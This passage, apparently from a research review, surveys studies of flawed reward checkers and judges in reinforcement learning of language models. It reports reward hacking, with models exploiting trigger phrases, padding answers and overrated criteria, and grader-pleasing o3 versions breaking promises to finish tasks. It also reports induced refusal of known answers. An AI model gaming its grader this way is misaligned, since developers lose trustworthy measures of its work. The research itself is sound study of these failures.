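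The likely reason is that two habits, writing the phrase and working out the right answer, compete early in training. The checker rewards either one. If the phrase is rare, most of the reinforcement goes to right answers, and since these seldom contain the phrase, it becomes rarer still. If the phrase is common enough, the model can settle into using it before it learns to do the sums.

This makes it difficult to predict a flaw's effect from the checker alone. When the researchers used the "python" checker to train another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that model never wrote the word, so the flaw did no harm. The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger earns a reward. When "python" earned a reward for a wrong answer only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

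The fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment does not fully fit this pattern. Meaningless answers must have been rare at first, and their conditional advantage was surely negative, yet they eventually took over. One possible reason is that the mathematics problems were much harder than the sums. A trick adds little reward for a model that already gets nine sums in ten right, but on competition problems many groups contain no right answer, so a deceptive answer can be the only one that passes. Huang and colleagues also scored 32 times as many outputs per step, which gave rare tricks more chances to appear.

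Using the perfect checker for one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the loss from the errors that caused plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct working.

### Rubrics, weak judges and missing criteria

Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have a single answer to match, so developers often have a judge apply a rubric instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The judge may give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

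They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini, a weak and cheap model, as the judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which was more accurate but more expensive. Three stronger models graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect training.

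Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the judge had newly credited and calculated what share all three stronger models rejected.

| Judge used in training | False share of new credit, medical | False share of new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria. But during training, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while the scores the stronger models gave rose much less and then levelled off. Medical runs with larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed the same growth in false credit. The three stronger models could share some of the judge's mistakes, and the researchers ran each setup only once, but the difference between the two judges is large in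 both subjects.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept rising until the end.

The judges made similar mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a treatment but not the reason for it. They also credited points an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea instead of the required one. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the model was mostly producing more of the answers the judge already overrated. Another 2026 paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length as typical ways of exploiting such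 judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without stronger graders. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the judge's scores were still rising and within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked.

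A better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

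About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for the presence of facts, disclaimers or formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. The trained model wrote longer answers that contained more claims, including more false ones. Similarly, in the experiment on authorization policies, a model trained with a program that deducted nothing for superfluous features learned to pad its explanations.

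Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the rubrics correlational because they did not train a model on rubrics that gave correctness more weight. The judges without rubrics may also dislike long answers more than patients would, but length alone would not explain the increase in false claims.

Even so, overall quality declined less with the stronger judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions. HealthBench did not show the remaining decline, possibly because its rubrics also give most of their weight to what an answer includes.

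### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards, which could carry over to a different grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned them on documents about what the grader rewards. When the documents said that the grader rewards task completion, a late version broke an explicit promise in order to complete a task 87% of the time, compared with 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

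Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. But the effect may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3 and found that reinforcement learning had not made the model favour its grader.

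## What a model inherits from a judge's mistakes

If the same trick fools a judge on every question, a model can exploit that mistake throughout its work. Many mistakes concern only one answer to one question and might not affect anything else the model does. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 814 training runs to find out which of a grader's verdicts, right or wrong, change a model's behavior on new questions.

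### Teaching a model when to abstain

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used GRPO on 750 questions from one public collection (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open), and the model usually saw each question about five times. The test used about 750 other questions from the same collection.

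They compared four kinds of grader:

- an answer key, which matches the answer against a list of accepted strings;
- five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which see the question and the answer but no key;
- two better-informed judges, namely Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one of the five smaller judges with the correct answer in its prompt;
- artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

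Each smaller judge outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether an answer is correct, and the researchers accepted the answer if the probability of "Yes" exceeded a threshold. With the judge Qwen3.5-9B at the usual threshold of 0.5, many wrong answers passed, so the models learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers had to raise the threshold to teach abstention. The table shows the effect on Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions. Of those answers, 83% were right.

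| Setting | Threshold | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.500 | 80% | 13% | 49% |
| Matched to the answer key's acceptance rate | 0.798 | 64% | 26% | 18% |
| About half accepted | 0.940 | 49% | 42% | 6% |
| Strictest | 0.982 | 37% | 56% | 2% |

At the strictest setting, a judge accepts only 37% of all answers, so even a perfect judge would have to reject more than half of the right ones. But judges differ in which right answers they reject.

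### Verdicts that stay with one question

One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs. It chose them without any pattern, using a hash, a calculation that turns text into an arbitrary but repeatable number. After the model was trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, so the model had learned many of the particular errors that the grader rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of its wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

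The effects of real judges' wrong approvals were also mostly limited to the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The model learned these answers by training on the same question repeatedly. Extra training steps made little difference if the number of repetitions stayed the same.

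A lenient judge still leads to more wrong answers on new questions, because the model doesn't learn to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions after training with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge at its default threshold, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

Correct verdicts did not carry over much either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a simple rule applied to the untrained one: sample 32 answers to each question, give the most common one, and abstain as often as the trained model did, on the questions where the fewest samples agree. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the rule on new questions. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher, and those whose judge saw the correct answer scored 1.0 higher, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Training mainly taught the models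 to do in one attempt what had taken 32 samples and a vote.

The models trained with these three graders corrected some wrong answers, but they also made some right answers wrong. Yue and Vance estimate that the graders' knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per 100 questions, after allowing for similar changes in models whose grader had no outside information.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) agree about abstention but report larger gains in accuracy. When they filtered an untrained model's answers by how well its samples agreed, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% for a model trained to abstain. But training with a reward only for correct answers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points on the same three kinds of question. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza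 and colleagues (2026) also got some benefit from correctness labels. They trained a separate model to decide which answers to release. On TriviaQA, it released more answers with fewer errors than a filter based on the original model's confidence, but on NQ-open it did worse than never answering.

Yue and Vance's results also depend on a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training changed 8–17% of answers to new questions with the penalty and 22–94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6%. Bad verdicts may therefore do much wider damage under training methods that omit the penalty, as some do.

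### Twelve answers about former states

Some rejections did spread to questions outside the training set. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states on a test list, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. None of the 270 appeared in training. The PopQA training set had 17 questions about other former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the strictest setting, the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training with this judge, Llama refused to give 98% of the 187 capitals it had known, but only 1% of the capitals it knew for present-day states.

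The judge rated most of these answers as probably correct. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but an answer needed 98.2% to be accepted. GRPO then favours a refusal over the right answer. If seven of eight rollouts say "Rome" and earn 0, while one says "I don't know" and earns 0.5, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65 and each right answer has an advantage of −0.38.

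Strictness accounts for part of the loss. The researchers also trained models with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, so that the models abstained about as often overall as those trained with the judges. Llama then refused to give 50% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Qwen refused 19%. After training with the four judges tested at the strictest setting, Llama refused 89–98% and Qwen refused 53–82%.

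To test whether the twelve verdicts were responsible for the rest, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only those twelve by hand. The first four rows of the table use rejections from another judge, Mistral-Nemo-12B, at its strictest setting. The last two use rejections from Qwen3.5-9B at the setting where it accepts as many answers as the key does.

| Setting copied | Rejected of the twelve | Former-state capitals refused, Llama | Same, Qwen |
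|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strictest | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strictest | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strictest | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Matched to the key | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| Matched to the key | 12 | 90% | not tested |

The last two rows are the most worrying because Llama abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary PopQA questions. A developer watching the overall abstention rate would not have noticed that the model had stopped answering a whole category of questions. Each row has only two or three runs per model, but the evidence is strong because every run with all twelve answers rejected lost more capitals than any run with none rejected.

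The models also distinguished former states from present-day ones more sharply than their judges did. OLMo-2-13B, another judge, would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 89% of the former-state capitals it had known and 5% of the present-day ones.

The models trained with the strictest judges could still produce most of the answers they had withheld. When the researchers prevented them from saying "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 95% of the cases it had refused, and Qwen in 90%.

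As with capitals, the judges had rejected many right answers to questions asking which country a place is in. After training with the judges, Llama refused to answer 83% of new questions of this kind that it had previously known well. It refused 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

Both categories involve short factual answers, and the effect was weaker in three smaller models. Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful. The judges' rejections of harmless answers to these requests did not concentrate in any category, so Yue and Vance could not test whether a model would learn such a pattern.

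### Why a pattern matters

To compare errors, the researchers divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means the error had no effect on new questions, and 1 means it affected them as much as the training questions.

| Grader's error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
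| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers on particular question types | 0.77–0.87 |

A judge's errors spread to new questions only if they follow a pattern the model can recognize in the question or in its own answer. Otherwise, the model can only memorize them one by one. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports a similar result for image classifiers. Networks trained on partly random labels first learn patterns that many examples share, and memorize the exceptions later.

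Treating all of a judge's mistakes as noise is therefore misleading. Memorizing the hash grader's approvals is a form of overfitting, so it does not look like regularization either. But that grader gave the same verdict every time, and errors drawn afresh for each rollout would give the model less to memorize.

When a judge wrongly rejects answers that fit a pattern, a model can sometimes avoid the pattern. When Egashira and colleagues rejected sums written in a particular format, their models switched to another format and kept improving. Llama, however, could not make "Rome" acceptable by writing it differently, and it could earn half the reward by refusing to answer.

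False rejections can also do harm when they follow no pattern, because they make abstaining the higher-reward choice more often. On NQ-open, exact checking against the answer key rejected 37–39% of right answers, across all kinds of questions. After training with this checker, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than before training. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the model refusing every question.

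### Why a vote of judges did not help

A majority vote would remove most of the judges' mistakes if those mistakes were unrelated. Yue and Vance trained with the majority verdict of their five judges, again accepting 35% of answers. Llama still refused 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 85%, because the vote had rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. A looser vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but they did not train with one.

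Other work suggests that shared mistakes are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences were related, and estimated how many independent judges would provide the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the full panel on one set of questions and better on two others.

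More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

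Two training experiments show the limits of averaging judges' scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average score of four models as the reward. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) averaged two judges' rubric scores for medical answers. The trained model scored 0.307 on HealthBench, while training with each judge alone gave scores of 0.296 and 0.338. The score rose to 0.347 when training ignored the roughly 5% of rollouts on which the judges disagreed most. But a filter based on disagreement can't catch an error that both judges make.

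### Rewarding the model's own usual answer

Since a grader's knowledge of individual answers added so little, Yue and Vance tried a reward that needed no judge or answer key during training. Majority-vote rewards already existed for mathematics, but this one also had to teach the model to abstain. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the model before training. If at least 20 agreed, that answer earned the reward, whether or not it was true. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned the reward.

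Across the six combinations of model and question set, this reward did almost as well as the answer key, averaging 0.2 points lower (95% interval, 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). Qwen refused only 9% of the questions about former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 11%.

The average is close partly because of the answer key's faults. The model's own vote beat the key only on NQ-open, where the key rejects many right answers. In the other four combinations, the vote was 1.2 points worse on average.

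Most of that gap came from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time, so the reward encouraged it to answer too often. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but choosing that threshold requires some questions with known answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, found the same weakness in six models fine-tuned to abstain when their own confidence was low. They detected no difference between this method and fine-tuning with correctness labels, but the method could not catch confidently wrong answers.

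The better-informed judges still gave the best results. Sonnet's verdicts led to scores 2.0 points higher on average than the model's own vote did, and verdicts from the judge that saw the correct answer led to scores 3.1 points higher. Neither judge made the models give up the former-state capitals.

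## Random errors added to an exact checker

The hash grader in Yue and Vance's experiment repeated its mistakes, so the model could memorize them. Other researchers have added random errors to exact checkers, and their results are evidence about whether errors that do not repeat can act as a regularizer.

Models often tolerate many random reward errors, but no experiment has yet shown that these errors improve generalization. In the experiment with the most repeat runs, the average score was slightly lower at every error rate than with the clean checker. At low error rates, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so a small benefit remains possible.

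### Noise that regularizes in supervised learning

The idea is plausible because some kinds of noise do regularize in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known target outputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved that adding small random changes to a network's inputs has the same effect as adding a penalty to its training error. The penalty is larger when the output changes more sharply with the input, so training favours smoother functions.

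A model with a single weight w, which predicts wx for an input x with target t, shows why. If the noise ξ has a mean of zero and a variance of v, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(w(x+\xi)-t)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(wx-t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v\,w^2$$

The last term is larger for larger weights, so the noise pushes w towards zero. Noise ε added to the target instead gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-t-\varepsilon)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(wx-t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

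Here the last term does not contain w, so it does not affect which weights minimize the error. Bishop notes that, with enough data, a network averages over noise in its targets. A wrong reward resembles target noise because it changes the score but not the question. Bishop's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect reward errors to regularize.

Noise in the targets can regularize in a less direct way. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied training in which every step adds a fresh random amount, +σ or −σ, to each target. The noise doesn't change the average update, but it jostles the model from step to step. If the training error rises steeply around the current solution, the jostling is costly, and the model drifts towards a flatter solution, where small changes to its weights matter less. Flatter solutions often generalize better.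 Damian and colleagues proved that training approaches a point where the slope of this combined quantity is close to zero:

$$L + \lambda R, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

L is the training error, R is a penalty for sharpness, η is the step size and B is the number of examples per step. Doubling η and halving B would make the penalty four times as strong.

The proof requires that the model be large enough to fit its training data perfectly, that it start close to such a fit, and that the noise be new at every step. The noise must also keep moving the model after it fits the data, since that is when the model shifts from one good fit to a flatter one.

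### What a reversed verdict does in GRPO

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) mainly studied a checker that sometimes reverses all its verdicts for a group. Suppose it does this with probability p, so that each reward r becomes 1 − r. The group's mean m becomes 1 − m and its standard deviation s stays the same. Each rollout's advantage therefore changes sign:

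$$A' = \frac{(1-r)-(1-m)}{s} = -\frac{r-m}{s} = -A$$

Averaged over the random reversals, the advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 0.15, the average advantage is 0.7A. In a group of eight with two right answers, the average advantage of a right answer falls from +1.73 to +1.21, and the average advantage of a wrong answer goes from −0.58 to −0.40. At p = 0.5 the average advantage is zero, and above that its sign reverses, so training favors wrong answers over right ones.

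The weaker signal explains why a model can learn from a checker that is often wrong, but weakening the signal doesn't regularize training. Multiplying every advantage by 0.7 does not change which answers training favours. Suppose a model solves some training problems with a trick that works only on those problems, and others with a general method. The errors weaken the reward for both by the same factor, whereas a regularizer would have to discourage the trick more. Slower learning can limit overfitting if training stops after a fixed number of steps, but a developer could get the same benefit by training without the added errors and stopping earlier.

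Any regularizing effect would have to come from the random variation around the average, as in the proof by Damian and colleagues. At p = 0.15, the standard deviation of this variation for a single group is 0.71 times A, about as large as the average signal.

However, reversing every verdict in a group cannot perturb a model on problems it has already mastered. If all the rollouts pass, the reversal makes them all fail, so their rewards are still tied and the update is zero. Errors that strike single rollouts break such ties. With 16 rollouts that are all right and a 10% chance of reversing each verdict, at least one verdict is wrong in 81% of groups. If exactly one is wrong, the right answer that was marked wrong gets an advantage of about −3.9. These updates cancel out on average, so they come closer to the random perturbations in the supervised-learning proof. If random reward errors do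 regularize, the effect is therefore more likely to come from errors in single rollouts than from reversals of whole groups.

### Unequal error rates

Most checkers do not accept and reject wrongly at the same rate. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

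$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on whether the answer is right. J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, and 0.50 for the judge that rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict the course of training. They treat each question as a choice among a few ways of answering and follow the average effect of GRPO, ignoring the luck of sampling. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way, the share w of wrong answers changes at the rate

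$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out.
- If J is zero, training has no direction.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, errors slow learning but do not change its final result. They estimate that training with a checker at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial errors, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

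The prediction applies only to random errors. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker that accepted any output containing "reason step by" started with a J of about 0.85, yet the model ended with 2% of its answers right.

The doubling is also only a rough guide. According to the same equations, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect checker, where t is training time, but only to 1/t if the checker rejects any right answers at random. Late in training, cutting the share of wrong answers from 10% to 1% would therefore multiply the total training time by about three with the perfect checker but by ten with false rejections, so with a realistic amount of training, a model that is only learning more slowly can look as if it will never catch up.

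### Repeated runs on short Python programs

Plesner and colleagues trained models on 374 MBPP problems and tested them on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. Training ran for about 260 steps of 48 problems each, so each training problem came up about 33 times. This repetition makes the experiment a better test of regularization than the one on decimal sums, which had no repeated problems.

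The researchers compared four patterns of error, each of which grouped the checker's wrong results in a different way. The table shows each model's best score when the chance of an error was 10%. Scores are the average share of tests passed on the 90 problems, according to the error-free checker.

| What the errors reverse | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean checker) | 0.901 | 0.905 |
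| Every result for the whole group | 0.886 | 0.900 |
| One test's results, for every rollout | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All the results for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results, independently | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors applied to each rollout separately lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, more than errors shared by the group did. Separate errors are the kind that can perturb a model on problems it has mastered, so this result counts somewhat against the idea that random errors regularize training. But each setting had only one to three runs.

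Real errors fall between these extremes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured how strongly answer matchers' mistakes cluster, using a correlation that is 0 if the errors in a group are independent and 1 if the matcher gets either all or none of a group wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 for groups of eight, although differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of it. Even complete clustering would differ in effect from a group reversal, because an answer matcher's errors are mostly false rejections. If it rejects every right answer in a group, all the rollouts are marked wrong and the model learns nothing from that group.

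The first version of the paper, from April 2026, suggested that the models overfit when the checker made no errors and that a few errors act as a regularizer. The evidence was the score at the end of training. Qwen3 8B finished at 0.880 with 10% group reversals and at 0.864 with the clean checker (a figure from two runs), which suggested that the errors had prevented a late decline.

A revised version added runs and compared them at the same points in training. At step 259, the average was 0.884 for four clean runs and 0.883 for six runs with 10% reversals, so the apparent benefit disappeared. The table shows each setting's average over two late checkpoints and the fraction of the signal that the formula predicts will remain.

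| Chance of reversing a group | Runs | Signal left | Score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.7 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
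| 40% | 4 | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (too variable for a useful interval) |

Scores fell by no more than a point at error rates up to 20%, and by about 2 points at 30%. The intervals at 10–20% are wide enough to include anything from a gain of nearly 2 points to a loss of nearly 3. They reflect only differences between runs, and another set of 90 problems might give different results.

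Some of the paper's other results were better with the errors. When Plesner and colleagues counted a program as right only if it passed all three tests, the best Pass@1 was 84.1% with 10% reversals and 81.4% with the clean checker. With 16 attempts, the figures were 92.2% and 89.4%. But each figure comes from two runs, and the 16-attempt difference is two or three problems. Taking the best checkpoint could also favour the noisy runs, because the researchers tested most of the later noisy runs twice as often, giving them more chances at a lucky high score.

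Llama 3.1 8B had the largest decline for a regularizer to correct. Its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 with the clean checker, and from 0.651 to 0.542 with 10% of verdicts reversed. The errors may have reduced the decline, but most of it still happened, and the noisy result is from a single run.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on 250 graduate-level science questions and tested it on 198 others. Its best score was 60.0% with the clean checker, 60.4% with 5% of the checker's verdicts reversed, and 60.3% with 30% reversed. Each gain is equivalent to less than one test question.

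The first version used a toy problem, a search for the lowest point of a surface with many dips, to explain why errors might help. Moderate noise helped the search escape shallow dips. The revision points out that this problem has no separate training and test data, so it can't show whether noise prevents overfitting. The toy problem also added random amounts to the rewards instead of reversing them. The revision concludes that the experiments do not establish a regularizing benefit.

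### A judge with the same error rate

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test. This allows a rough comparison between a judge's errors and random errors at similar rates.

| Source of the reward | Verdicts that were wrong | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | None | 0.900 |
| Unit tests with random group reversals | 15% | 0.892 |
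| Judge with 30 billion parameters | About 15% | 0.871 |
| Unit tests with random group reversals | 30% | 0.880 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | About 30% | 0.704 |

Random reversals at a 30% rate lowered the score by 2 points, while the smaller judge, which was wrong about as often, reduced it by almost 20. The smaller judge often passed incorrect code, and it gave much higher rewards during training than the larger judge did, even though the model learned less. Each judge had only one training run, and random errors within a group might have lowered the score more than whole-group reversals did. Still, with a gap this large, a developer who knows that a judge is right 70% of the time can't assume that its errors will do as little harm as random ones.

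The first version also advised developers to worry more about false acceptances than false rejections. The revision withdraws much of the support for this advice. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the two error rates separately by randomly deciding, for each group, whether to accept all the wrong results and whether to reject all the right ones. If only one of these happens, the results are all accepted or all rejected, so they tie. If both happen, the advantages change sign. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chance of either outcome, so the experiment could not show which kind of error is worse.

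### Reversed rewards and wrong answer keys

Other experiments appear to give conflicting results on how much error training can tolerate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards for mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with nearly 76% with clean rewards. According to the formula, only a fifth of the signal remains at this error rate, yet the model made about 95% of the gain it made with clean rewards.

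Gupta and Joshi report that the reversals applied to whole questions and that the training algorithm was PPO. At a reversal rate of 50%, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

We may also learn little about checking answers from Qwen's result. Lv and colleagues found that the same model scored above 70% when they rewarded it only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Wrong verdicts can't reduce the gain much if most of it doesn't depend on the verdicts being correct.

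In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They put wrong answers in the answer key and left the checker unchanged. Earlier researchers had done this using wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found little harm. Zhu and Kang rechecked that data and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because either the problem had several valid answers or the original check had missed an equivalent form.

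After they removed these, 12,769 problems with wrong keys remained. Training the same model on them gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct keys, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained entirely on wrong keys solved fewer problems than before training.

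A wrong key does more damage than a random reversal because it is wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 and the key lists 15. The checker rejects every right answer, so FNR is 1 for this question. If half of the model's wrong answers are 15, FPR is 0.5 and J is −0.5. Training moves the model towards 15 each time the question appears. A random reversal also rewards wrong answers, but it spreads the reward over all of them, and if the checker redraws its errors, it will probably reward 12 on the next pass.

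The wrong answer keys made this worse because they were answers the model tended to give. It found them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. The researchers found errors in 372 of the 600 training examples they took from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model must turn into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals.

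Training can therefore tolerate randomly reversed rewards and still be harmed by wrong answer keys. Wrong keys are more common in practice, because a deterministic checker gives the same verdict every time. Zhu and Kang make this objection to the experiment by Lv and colleagues. The finding that training survives 40% random errors does not show that it would survive an answer key that is 40% wrong.

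### Whether more computing power closes the gap

If random errors only slow learning, more training should make up for them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested a version of this prediction with two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. It added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and increased the number of rollouts per question. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in rollouts helped less than the one before.

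This is evidence against the idea that developers can make up for a poor checker by adding rollouts, but it doesn't directly test the "rate, not fate" prediction, which is about longer training. Extra rollouts make each update depend less on luck, but they don't change J.

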